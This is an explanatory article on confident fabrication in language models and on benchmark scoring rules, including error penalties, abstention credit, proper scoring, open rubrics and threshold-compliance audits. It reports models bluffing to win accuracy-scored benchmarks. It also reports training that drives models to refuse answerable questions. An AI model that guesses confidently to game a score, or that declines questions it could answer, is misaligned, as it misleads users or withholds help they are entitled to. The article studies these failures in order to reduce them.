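# Reducing confident fabrication in language models: proposed changes to evaluation and training

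## What confident fabrication is and how training and testing favour it

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. They answer many questions correctly, but they also make plausible, specific and false statements in the same assured tone. Researchers call these hallucinations or confident fabrications. The model could instead abstain by saying "I don't know" or asking for missing context. Most of the remedies under discussion try to reward abstention more or bluffing less, either in the tests developers use to compare models or during training.

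Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a Nature paper from OpenAI and the Georgia Institute of Technology, begin with a small example. In November 2025 they asked three chatbots, "What does PGGB stand for?" ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". Claude offered the name of an investment fund and said that it traded on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, replied "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none of them asked where the abbreviation came from. (A diagram in the paper by Kalai and colleagues includes one plausible source, the Production Guild of Great Britain.)

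The paper traces answers like these to a statistical pressure in the early part of training and to tests that reward guessing. It supports the first claim with a theorem and the second with a very short calculation and a survey.

### False facts from error-free text

Developers train a model in two broad stages. Pretraining produces a base model by teaching it to predict the next word in a large body of text. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant through fine-tuning on example conversations and reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward answers more likely. One aim of post-training is to reduce false statements.

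Kalai and colleagues show that language models would fabricate even if their training text contained no errors, though text from the web contains many. This is because pretraining provides only examples of good text, with nothing labelled false. Those examples are enough where text follows rules, so large base models rarely misspell a word or leave a bracket open. They are not enough for facts such as birthdays, which follow no rule. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied an earlier version of the paper, illustrates this with photographs of pets. Given millions of labelled photos, a program can learn to tell cats from dogs, but no number of photos will teach it to work out a pet's birthday from its picture.

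In training text, a person's name followed by "was born on" usually leads to a date. A model that matches the text well will therefore give a date even for an obscure person whose birthday never appears there. Since nothing in the text favours one date over another, the model will spread its probability across the calendar, and the date it produces will be wrong 364 times in 365.

### From judging statements to producing them

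Turning this intuition into a theorem takes care, because the theorem must also hold for models that never err. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture Kalai gave at MIT, lists three: a model that answers "I don't know" to everything, a model that only repeats valid statements from its training data, and a perfect model that reproduces the true distribution of text.

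The proof goes by way of an easier task, which is to read a statement and answer the question "is this response valid?" The test for this task mixes true and false statements in equal parts. True statements turn up in the same proportions as in the training text, while every plausible false statement has the same chance of turning up. Any language model can take the test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. Write F for the number of plausible false statements. If the model gives a statement a probability above 1/F, count that as a verdict of "valid"; otherwise count it as "invalid". The misclassification rate is the share of wrong verdicts. For any language model and any error-free training text, Kalai and colleagues prove that

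> rate of false output ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (number of valid statements ÷ number of false statements) − miscalibration

So generating valid text is harder than recognising it, by a factor of about two, because the two tasks weight mistakes differently. A false statement that passes as valid makes up only 1/(2F) of the test, but it passes because the model gives it a probability above 1/F, so the model produces it at least twice as often as the test contains it. The true statements that fail do so because the model gives each of them a low probability. Together they make up some share of the training text and half that share of the test. In a calibrated model's output, low-probability statements make up the same share as in the training text. There are too few true statements to fill that share at such low probabilities, so most of it must be false.

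The ratio of valid to false statements is small when a question has many wrong answers. A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and an admission of ignorance. The theorem's miscalibration term is the gap between the share of the model's output that lies above the 1/F cut-off and the share of the training text that does. Keeping this gap small is a much weaker requirement than calibration in the general sense, which means that confidence matches frequency. For example, when a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains on about 30% of those days.

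Pretraining pushes this gap towards zero. If a model gave too much total probability to the statements above the cut-off, scaling those probabilities down would reduce its loss, so training would not yet have reached a minimum. Measurements of real models are consistent with this. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the Nature paper, reprints OpenAI's results showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that base models are also well calibrated on the meaning of open-ended answers, though it tested them on only four datasets.

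A model that always says "I don't know" shows how the terms fit together. True statements make up half the test and the model rejects nearly all of them, so twice its misclassification rate is close to 1. All of its output goes to one response, so if that response is rare in the training text, the model's miscalibration is also close to 1. The two terms then nearly cancel, and the bound is about zero, as it should be for a model that never says anything false.

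### Facts that appear only once

For facts without a pattern, a simple count gives the size of the problem. Kalai and Santosh Vempala introduced it in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), and the Nature paper extends it to cover questions and abstentions. The count relies on an estimator that goes back to Alan Turing. The share of a sample made up of items seen exactly once, called the singleton rate, estimates the chance that the next item from the same source is not in the sample.

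Suppose the training text contains a billion statements of people's birthdays, and 200 million of them are about people whose birthday appears only once, so the singleton rate is 20%. About 20% of further birthday statements from the same source would then be about people whose birthdays were not in the training text, and the model would have no information about those birthdays. A pretrained model should therefore fabricate answers to at least about 20% of birthday questions drawn from that source.

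The exact bound, which holds with 99% probability, is slightly lower than this figure. The ratio of valid to false answers subtracts 2/364, or about half a percentage point. A sampling term of (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples, subtracts another half point when N is a billion. That leaves a lower bound of 19%, minus any miscalibration. With a million examples, the sampling term alone would subtract almost 12 points, so the rule of thumb applies mainly to large bodies of text.

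The one-off people matter to the 20% figure because their number indicates how many other people the text left out. The model may well have memorised the one-off people's own birthdays, so the 20% is not a claim about them. The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, relies on the fact that training cannot depend on answers missing from the training data. The missing birthdays might as well be drawn at random after training has finished, in which case no judgement about them can do better than a coin toss on average. The supplement also constructs a calibrated model that memorises every answer in its training data, abstains as often as the text does on the remaining questions, and otherwise guesses evenly. Its error rate is almost exactly the singleton rate, so in general no proof could raise the lower bound by much.

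Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on models simple enough to control completely. They trained bigram models, which choose each word based only on the previous one, on samples of 10,000 film facts, and varied the share of facts that occurred only once (the singleton rate). As this rate went from 0% to 100%, the rate of false output rose from about 0% to about 50%. That is half the increase that the singleton rate alone would suggest, but miscalibration also rose, and the bound subtracts it. Deliberately miscalibrating the models by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples cut false output by up to 40%.

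### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem applies to base models that match their training text, but the chatbots people use have also been through post-training. In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Their counterexample is a program that uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. An assistant that abstains on every birthday missing from its training data avoids errors in the same way. It is miscalibrated in the theorem's sense, because it says "I don't know" much more often than the phrase appears in its training text. This isn't a defect in an assistant, which can still report its confidence accurately.

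However, giving up calibration does not help by itself. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, worked within the 2023 framework and found that the deciding factor is whether a model produces statements absent from its training data. A model that does so will, with high probability, produce some false ones, whether or not it is calibrated.

Their result depends on that framework's assumption that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* that this assumption is reasonable for birthdays but not for science, where what chemists already know makes some untested compounds much more promising than others. They trained models on materials-science and genomics data with controlled shares of one-off facts, and the models trained on more one-off facts made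 more correct discoveries. A developer who removed one-off facts to reduce fabrication might also lose some of those discoveries.

The bound is also only a minimum, and models fabricate for reasons largely unrelated to one-off facts. Books and articles are usually mentioned in many places, so few references should appear only once in the training text, yet models have been notorious for inventing them. Sometimes the model is poorly suited to the task. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered that the word DEEPSEEK contains two or three Ds, probably in part because it processes text in chunks of several letters. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, gets it right. Real training text also contains errors, which models repeat.

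### Why a guess beats a blank

Post-training has reduced fabrication considerably but has not eliminated it. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They attribute much of the remaining fabrication to how the field tests models.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and a leaderboard ranks models by their benchmark scores. Developers consult these scores when they choose training data, methods and which version to release. Most benchmarks use binary grading, which gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A model's average score is its accuracy.

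If the model's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns nothing, so guessing scores better whenever p is above zero. On 3,650 birthday questions about complete strangers, a model that names random dates can expect about 10 points, with no deduction for the roughly 3,640 wrong dates, while a model that abstains gets none. The general proof in the Nature paper uses much the same reasoning. Whatever the model believes about the right answer, some answer has a positive chance of earning the point, and abstaining has no chance. Web search does not remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still scores better whenever the search finds nothing, but a penalty for wrong answers does. The calculation establishes which behaviour scores best, but not whether scoring is what makes models guess, which other researchers dispute.

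A comparison that OpenAI published in September 2025 illustrates the effect on a ranking. It tested two models, both now old, on SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Share of SimpleQA questions | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (accuracy) | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong (error rate) | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |

The accuracy of o4-mini is two points higher than that of the small GPT-5 model, but o4-mini also gave 49 more wrong answers per hundred questions. Of the questions each model attempted, the GPT-5 model got about 46% right and o4-mini about 24%. Kalai and colleagues reran the test for the Nature paper and found a similar pattern. O4-mini was again a few points more accurate, but its error rate was 76.8%, compared with 20.8% for the GPT-5 model. The comparison is evidence of what accuracy fails to measure, but not of why o4-mini guesses,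 because the two models differ in many ways besides their readiness to abstain.

Kalai and colleagues checked the scoring rules of ten benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards, as they stood in mid-2025, and found that nine use binary grading and give no credit for "I don't know". Eight of the ten came from HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, which collect existing benchmarks. HELM Capabilities had five and the Open LLM Leaderboard had six, with three in common (MMLU-Pro, GPQA and IFEval). The other two benchmarks, which have their own leaderboards, were SWE-bench, with 2,294 programming problems from GitHub, and Humanity's Last Exam, with 2,500 difficult academic questions. Humanity's Last Exam also publishes a separate calibration figure, but its main score is accuracy.

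The exception is WildBench, in which another language model grades replies to real users' requests on a scale of 1 to 10. Even there, an abstention would probably count as unhelpful and score 3 or 4, while a fair reply that contains hallucinations can score 5 or 6 under the grading instructions. Language-model graders also sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct.

Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and the researchers chose them for prominence. The Open LLM Leaderboard stopped updating in 2025. HELM as a whole contains hundreds of tests, and some do credit abstention. For example, the correct answer to many questions in BBQ, a social bias test on HELM's safety leaderboard, is that one cannot know.

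## Scoring rules that make abstaining worthwhile

Guessing beats abstaining under binary grading because a wrong answer costs nothing, and the simplest remedy is to charge for it. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points, where L is the error penalty. If a model's best answer has probability p of being right, answering earns on average

> p − (1 − p)L = (1 + L)(p − t), where t = L/(1 + L)

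The average score for answering is positive when p, the chance of being right, is above the confidence threshold t, and negative when p is below it. The best policy is therefore to answer when p exceeds t and to abstain otherwise. By the same formula, misjudging whether to answer loses almost nothing on average when p is close to t, while a hopeless guess under a heavy penalty loses nearly L points.

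Turning the formula round gives L = t/(1 − t), so the penalty climbs steeply as the threshold nears certainty. A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1, 75% needs 3, 90% needs 9 and 99% needs 99. (The OpenAI preprint of 2025 pairs the 75% threshold with a penalty of 2, which is a misprint for 3.)

The rule is much older than language models. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, studied programs that sort inputs such as images into categories and may reject an input, which usually means passing it to a person. Chow's rule is to reject an input whenever the most likely category's probability is below a threshold. The threshold depends on how much worse an error is than a rejection. Raising it removes errors but also discards some answers that would have been right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a later paper on classifying remote-sensing images, shows that the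 rule is no longer optimal when the program's probabilities are inaccurate.

### Where a ranking flips

Suppose two models with the same knowledge take the same 100-question test. Both know 50 answers for certain. On another 20 questions they have a good hunch, which is right 80% of the time, and on the last 30 they have a weak guess, which is right 20% of the time. The first model answers everything and gets 72 right and 28 wrong. The second abstains on the 30 weak guesses and gets 66 right and 4 wrong.

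| Error penalty L | Confidence threshold t | Model that always answers | Model that skips weak guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 72 | 66 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 44 | 62 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −12 | 54 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −180 | 30 |

The ranking reverses at a penalty of 0.25, where the threshold equals the 20% chance that a weak guess is right. Above that penalty, the guesser loses more points on its 24 extra wrong answers than it gains from its 6 extra correct ones.

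At L = 9, the second model's hunches also fall below the threshold, and skipping them would raise its score from 30 to 50, but at L = 3 skipping them would lower its score from 54 to 50. No fixed degree of caution is best at every penalty, which is one argument for telling the model the penalty.

The ranking of real models can reverse at much smaller penalties. In the SimpleQA rerun by Kalai and colleagues, o4-mini was only 4.6 points more accurate than the small GPT-5 model, so any penalty above about 0.08 reverses their order. At a penalty of 1, o4-mini scores −56.2 and the GPT-5 model −4.8, both worse than the 0 scored by a program that always answers "I don't know".

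A penalty of 1 gives what Anthropic calls the net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Horokh and Rizzo note in their lecture summary that this score still encourages a model to guess whenever it is more than 50% sure, and that one fixed penalty cannot suit every kind of error. A wrong load limit for a lift can do far more harm than a wrong expansion of "PGGB". In principle, the penalty L should equal the harm of a wrong answer divided by the benefit of a right one, each measured against giving no answer, but a benchmark's designers seldom know either quantity.

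### Paying for abstentions instead

A benchmark can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving 1 point for a correct answer, t points for an abstention and 0 for an error. If abstaining earns 0.75 points, a guess is worth making only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues chose this version for their experiments because they consider it easier to understand.

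The two schemes are equivalent. Subtracting t from every payoff in the abstention-credit scheme gives 1 − t for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −t for an error, which is the scale that *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses. Dividing by 1 − t then gives 1, 0 and −L. At t = 0.75, for example, the two models above earn 72 and 88.5 points with abstention credit. Subtracting 75 and dividing by 0.25 turns these scores into the −12 and 54 in the table.

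The same conversion applies to every model, so it cannot change a ranking at a single threshold, but it can when a benchmark averages over several thresholds. At t = 0.9 the two models are 210 points apart on the penalty scale and 21 apart on the credit scale, while at t = 0.5 the gaps are 18 and 9. An average on the penalty scale therefore depends much more on the strictest threshold than an average on the credit scale does.

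### Scoring stated probabilities

Another approach is to make the model answer every question and report a confidence, c, which is its stated probability of being right. Users can then ignore answers below a threshold they choose. The difficulty is finding a score that rewards honest reports.

An obvious candidate, c points for a right answer and 1 − c for a wrong one, fails. A model that is 70% sure would average 0.58 points by reporting 70% and 0.70 by reporting 100%. A score that avoids this problem, so that the true belief always has the highest expected value, is called a proper scoring rule. The two best known, written here as penalties, are

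> Brier score: (1 − c)² if the answer is right, c² if it is wrong
>
> Logarithmic score: −ln c if the answer is right, −ln(1 − c) if it is wrong

If a model reports confidence c and its true chance of being right is p, the expected Brier penalty is p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c², which simplifies to (c − p)² + p(1 − p). Only the first term depends on c, so the expected penalty is lowest when c = p. At p = 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.21 if the model reports 70%, 0.25 if it reports 50% and 0.30 if it reports 100%. For the logarithmic score, setting the derivative of the expected penalty to zero gives p/c = (1 − p)/(1 − c), which also holds only at c = p. In practice, the two scores differ mainly in how heavily they penalize confident errors. The Brier penalty never exceeds 1, whereas the logarithmic penalty for a wrong answer is 4.6 at 99% confidence and infinite at 100%.

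Neither score on its own rewards knowledge. A model could give an absurd answer to every question, report 0% confidence and incur no penalty. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, analyse when a score leaves this loophole open. Adding 1 point for a correct answer to the Brier score closes it. A model that honestly reports its chance p of being right then earns p² on average, so it always gains by offering the answer most likely to be right. Adding 1 point to the logarithmic score isn't enough, because an answer honestly reported at 10% would average about −0.23, while a deliberately wrong answer reported at 0% would score 0.

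### From thresholds to proper scores

Averaging error penalties over different confidence thresholds turns them into a way to score confidence reports. Suppose a model reports confidence c in an answer that has probability p of being correct. A user with threshold t accepts the answer when c is at least t and otherwise treats it as an abstention. When c differs from p, users with thresholds between them make the wrong decision, accepting an answer they should have declined if c is too high, or losing an answer worth having if c is too low. An honest report gives every user the right decision, so it also maximises the average score over any mixture of users.

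*BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) defines the Behavioral Alignment Score by applying the penalty t/(1 − t) for wrong answers at every threshold t from 0 to 1 and weighting all thresholds equally. At confidence c, a right answer scores c and a wrong one scores c + ln(1 − c). At 90% confidence, a right answer scores 0.9 and a wrong one −1.4. At 99%, a wrong answer scores −3.6.

The average score depends on the choice of scale too. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, also weight all thresholds equally, but they keep the payoffs for right and wrong answers fixed and vary the credit for abstaining. Their average is 1 point for a correct answer minus the Brier penalty. If they instead put most of the weight on thresholds near 0 and 1, they get a form of logarithmic score. Conversely, Tan and colleagues prove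 that every smooth score that rewards both honest confidence and best effort is a weighted average of threshold scores, plus fixed amounts for right and wrong answers. Choosing such a score therefore means deciding how much weight to give each kind of user.

### What calibration error leaves out

Some benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam, report calibration error instead of a proper score. The usual version groups answers by stated confidence, compares the average confidence in each group with the share that were right, and averages the gaps. A low error means that about 80% of the answers a model gives with 80% confidence are right. It doesn't mean that the model rarely hallucinates or that its stated confidence is useful. Kalai and colleagues give two extreme cases. A model that is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero, while one that is always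 right and always reports 0% has the worst possible error but never hallucinates.

Suppose two models each get 60 of 100 questions right. The first reports 60% confidence on every question. The second reports 100% on 50 questions and gets them all right, then reports 20% on the other 50 and gets 10 right. Both have zero calibration error, but a user who accepts only answers above 75% confidence gets none from the first model and 50 correct answers from the second. The Brier score measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, as well as calibration, so the first model's average penalty is 0.24 and the second's is 0.08.

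Calibration error averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, so it can also hide rare errors made with extreme confidence. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues found that because of such errors, models with similar calibration error could have very different Behavioral Alignment Scores. They tested twelve models, most of them now old, on mathematics, medicine and SimpleQA. Every model scored below zero on SimpleQA, which is worse than abstaining on every question. On competition mathematics, GPT-4o was more accurate than a small Mistral model but scored far lower, at −5.06, because it was so confident in its wrong answers.

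Even when a model reports its confidence accurately, readers still see its false answers. Kalai and colleagues observe that many readers ignore warnings of low confidence, and that in many applications it would be better to withhold such uncertain answers.

### Negative marking in human exams

Exams for people have penalized errors for decades. The OpenAI preprint lists India's JEE, NEET and GATE entrance exams, the AMC contests of the Mathematical Association of America and, in earlier years, the American SAT, AP and GRE tests. The thresholds are low because the penalties are mainly meant to cancel the gain from blind guessing on multiple-choice questions. The old SAT deducted a quarter of a point for a wrong answer on five-option questions, which made a blind guess worth nothing on average and set the threshold at 20%. NEET gives four marks for a right answer and deducts one for an error,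 so a blind guess among its four options still gains slightly on average. The AMC 10 and 12 instead give credit for abstaining, with 6 points for a right answer and 1.5 for a blank, which sets the threshold at 25%.

Penalties reduce guessing, but some people respond more than others. In Baldiga's *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, a laboratory experiment with practice questions from SAT history tests, everyone answered every question when errors carried no penalty. When errors were penalized, women skipped significantly more questions than men, although they knew the material as well and were as confident. Differences in attitudes to risk explained less than half of the gap, and people who skipped questions scored worse than equally knowledgeable people who did not. Iriberri and Rey-Biel, in *Brave Boys and Play-it-Safe Girls*, examined about 10,000 mathematics tests and found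 that girls and women left more blanks than boys and men when a blank earned a point, and that the extra blanks lowered their final scores. Coffman and Klinowski (2020), in *The impact of penalties for wrong answers on the gender gap*, found that dropping penalties from Chile's national entrance exam cut the gender gap in skipped questions by 70%.

How much this matters for admissions is less clear. Akyol, Key and Krishna studied Turkey's university entrance exam and found that women and high-ability students were more averse to risk, but that this had little effect on their scores. The effect is small because the groups have similar cut-offs for answering. VoxEU's *Precision versus bias*, an article on the same research, puts the cut-offs of the groups it compares at 26% and 27%, so they would act differently only when the best option's chance of being right fell between the two. The economists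 contrast this small bias with a large gain in precision, since raising the penalty from 0.25 to 1 would improve the exam about as much as lengthening it from 45 questions to 70.

The College Board, which runs the SAT, nevertheless abolished its penalty for wrong answers from 2016. Adams (2014), in *College Board Unveils 'Draft' Materials for New SAT*, reports that it wanted to discourage "extraneous test-taking strategies" and let students give their best answer to every question without fear. The Los Angeles Times' *SAT overhaul to make essay optional, end penalty for wrong answers* (2014) adds that the wider redesign aimed to reduce the advantage of expensive private tutoring. Bond, Bodger and colleagues (2013), in *Negatively-Marked MCQ Assessments That Reward Partial Knowledge Do Not Introduce Gender Bias*, note that university students may also consider negative marking unfair, and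 favour a format that gives partial credit for crossing out wrong options. *Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments* found that a similar format reduced blank answers without raising average grades.

Proper scoring rules give people another way to show partial knowledge. In *Gender, Confidence, and the Mismeasure of Intelligence, Competitiveness, and Literacy*, Harrison, Ross and Swarthout (2026) gave students 36 visual puzzles with eight options each and paid them by a version of the Brier score. Some students could back only one option, while others could spread 80 tokens across all eight. Women did much better when they could spread their tokens. They quote the statistician Leonard Savage, who complained in 1971 that ordinary tests promote "confusion between certainty and belief".

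### Which objections apply to models

The fairness objection matters little for models. An entrance exam should measure knowledge, and willingness to guess distorts that measurement, so some people unfairly lose university places. When testing a language model, however, the evaluator wants to measure willingness to guess. Anxiety, the other main complaint from classrooms, isn't a problem for benchmarks either.

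The objection about strategy is partly right, because a developer can raise a penalised score by adjusting how often a model abstains, without improving its knowledge. The penalty is partly meant to encourage that adjustment, but a model tuned to one threshold may serve users with other needs badly. A single score also doesn't show whether the model's knowledge or its abstention rate has changed. A net score of 62 could mean 62 right answers and no errors, or 81 right and 19 wrong. Publishing the shares of correct answers, errors and abstentions separately makes these cases distinguishable.

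Unlike cautious students, models also tend to answer too often. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models kept answering as the stated penalty rose, though their reported confidence barely changed, and their scores on two difficult benchmarks fell well below zero. Using the penalty as a training reward can have the opposite effect. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that such training can push a model towards refusing every question, including those it could answer correctly.

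## Telling the model how wrong answers will be scored

Test designers have usually applied error penalties only after the model has replied, so the model answers the same way whether an error loses it no points or nine. Kalai and colleagues propose putting the scoring rule in the question. They call a question that states the rule an open rubric, and one that omits it a closed rubric.

A short bracketed note after the question states how the answer will be scored. For a confidence threshold of 75%, it begins "Abstain if probability of being correct is < 75%" and adds that an abstention earns 75% of the credit for a correct answer. When errors carry no penalty, it begins "Never abstain. Make your best guess if unsure." A test can repeat the same question with a different threshold each time.

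Kalai and colleagues would also rather add the note to tests that developers already watch than rely on tests made specially to measure hallucination. A benchmark such as GPQA or SWE-bench could keep all its questions and still stop rewarding bluffs. Specialized hallucination tests rarely reach the leaderboards, and even an excellent one would have little influence, because a model that abstained more would gain on that test and lose on the many others that count only accuracy.

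### One model for every penalty

A model that isn't told the penalty has to use the same level of risk whatever the penalty is, and in the earlier 100-question example no single level was best at every penalty. A model that is told the penalty can answer everything at L = 0, skip the 30 weak guesses at L = 1 and L = 3, and skip the 20 hunches as well at L = 9. No other policy scores higher at any of the four penalties.

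Stating the penalty also makes it easier to agree on one. If a test penalises errors without disclosing the penalty, a developer whose model scores badly can fairly object that the penalty was wrong for the model's intended use. That objection is much weaker when the question includes the threshold, because the task is then to follow it. Even an arbitrary threshold works, just as an exam board can choose any reasonable negative mark if it prints the mark on the paper.

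Two small OpenAI models show how much the instruction can matter. On SimpleQA's plain questions, o4-mini was slightly more accurate than the small GPT-5 model. When Kalai and colleagues told both models never to abstain, the GPT-5 model was more accurate, at 21.8% to o4-mini's 20.2%. It now answered almost every question, about 62 more per hundred than before, but gained only about 6 correct answers per hundred, so roughly one extra guess in eleven was right. Abstaining on those questions had been sensible for any user who minded errors even slightly.

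### The four-model experiment

Kalai and colleagues then used all 4,326 questions in SimpleQA to test whether an open rubric would change a developer's decision about adopting a method that reduces hallucination. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, grades answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and says that an ideal model would not attempt questions it is unsure about. In practice, though, accuracy is often the headline result.

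The team queried four models in February 2026: Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Newer models have since replaced all four. (The guide to the experiment's code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper Evaluating large language models for accuracy*, lists GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5.)

The method tested was a consistency check. The model answers a question twice, independently, and then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, the first answer becomes the reply; otherwise the reply is "I don't know". The check works because a fabricated detail often changes between attempts. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday. The check takes three calls to the model instead of one.

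For the closed rubric, the team collected one set of answers and rescored it with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. For the open rubric, they asked the questions again with each threshold stated. The note does not allow abstaining at L = 0, so there they replaced the consistency check by prompting the model to pick the better of its two answers. The baseline was the average score of the same two answers without any check, which made small differences easier to detect.

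The table gives each model's score without the method and then with it. The score at L = 0 is accuracy, and the score at L = 1 is the net score.

| Model | Closed rubric, L = 0 | Closed rubric, L = 1 | Open rubric, L = 0 | Open rubric, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
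| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Under the usual scoring, in the first column, the check lowered every model's score. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 0.71 to 0.61, which would lower its rank on a leaderboard. When the rule was stated, the method helped every model at every penalty, and Gemini 3 Pro's score at L = 0 rose from 0.71 to 0.73. All the differences in the table are statistically significant.

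At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, even though the question stated the rule. They would have done better by abstaining every time. A negative score at L = 3 means fewer than 75% of the answers a model chose to give were right, and at L = 9, fewer than 90%. Kalai and colleagues report that abstention rose with each increase in the threshold in all cases except one, but it did not rise enough.

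### What stating the rule adds

Much of the improvement comes from having a penalty at all, even if the model doesn't know about it. At a hidden penalty of 1, the check raised all four scores. Subtracting a model's score at L = 1 from its accuracy gives its error rate, which for Gemini 3 Pro fell from 28% to 9%. The check therefore removed 19 wrong answers and 10 correct ones per hundred questions, which raises the net score at any penalty above about 0.5. For the other three models, that threshold is between about 0.2 and 0.4. A leaderboard that switched to net scores would therefore reward the check even if its questions stayed the same.

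The open rubric changes the verdict only at L = 0, where the two comparisons use different procedures. The check used under the closed rubric can only release an answer or withhold it, so it cannot correct a wrong one. Under the open rubric, the model chooses between two attempts and never abstains. Choosing the better attempt might well have raised accuracy under the closed rubric too, but the published experiment did not test this. The reversal at L = 0 is therefore not evidence that stating the rule improves the same method's score.

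A modest advantage of disclosing the scoring rule is that a system can withhold doubtful answers when errors are penalised and submit its best guess when they are not. If the rule is hidden, the developer has to pick one procedure for both cases, and accuracy scoring favours guessing.

Stating the rule, which takes one extra line of text, also changed the models' scores without any check. At L = 1, it raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22, about as much as the consistency check did with the rule hidden. It raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Gemini 3 Pro's by only 0.03. At L = 0, the instruction to guess barely affected three of the models but raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 0.37 to 0.46, because that model had been abstaining on about a third of the plain questions.

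The experiment covers one method and one set of short factual questions, and the team ran every model on default settings. It measures which version of a model would score better, but it did not test whether developers would then adopt that version.

### Behavioural calibration

A model is behaviourally calibrated if it answers when its chance of being right is above the stated threshold and abstains when that chance is below it. Santosh Vempala, who wrote the paper with researchers at OpenAI, said in a December 2025 talk that this target "could change depending on the context". Calibration usually concerns the probabilities a model reports, but a model can be behaviourally calibrated without stating a probability, because only its choice to answer or abstain matters.

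An auditor can check for it by asking the same questions at several thresholds and recording the correct answers, errors and abstentions each time:

- Coverage should never rise as the threshold rises.
- A question that the model declines at 50% should not get an answer at 75%.
- Of the answers given at a threshold of 75%, more than 75% should be right.
- The answers that the model gives at 50% but withholds at 75% should be right between 50% and 75% of the time.

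The last check is the most demanding because it tests where the model sets its cutoff for answering, as well as whether the cutoff moves in the right direction. In the 100-question example, the model gives its hunches at a threshold of 75% but withholds them at 90%, which is correct because the hunches are right 80% of the time.

A model that abstains on everything would pass all four checks, since it never gives an answer that could fail them. The auditor therefore also needs to see how the model answers the "never abstain" version of each question. If a model gets 90% of some group of questions right when it has to answer, but declines them all at a threshold of 50%, it is much too cautious.

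### Whether models follow a stated threshold

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, ran an audit of this kind on small open models. The main set was 12 versions of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, taken from successive stages of post-training. Moon gave them the bracketed note from the Nature paper word for word. In a second condition, Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows the average share of 500 short factual questions on which the models abstained.

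| Prompt | No rule | Threshold 50% | Threshold 75% | Threshold 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the added line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the added line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The added line had a very large effect, while the threshold had almost none. Without the line, a stricter threshold even made the models abstain slightly less. With the line, they abstained just as often at a 50% threshold as at 75%, so the 91% figure doesn't show that they were responding to the 75% threshold.

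Individual decisions were inconsistent too. Models without the added line declined a question at one threshold and then answered it at a stricter one on an average of 13.5% of questions, and on 40% for one version. A model with stable beliefs could not do this while following the rule. All 12 versions scored below zero at L = 3.

Small changes in wording affected abstention more than the threshold did. At a 75% threshold, two paraphrases of the rule produced abstention rates of 35% and 10%. A line that mentioned no threshold and only asked the model to say "I don't know" if it did not know produced 55%. Kalai and colleagues saw similar performance from their frontier models in a small trial that described the rule as a penalty, so small models may be more sensitive to wording.

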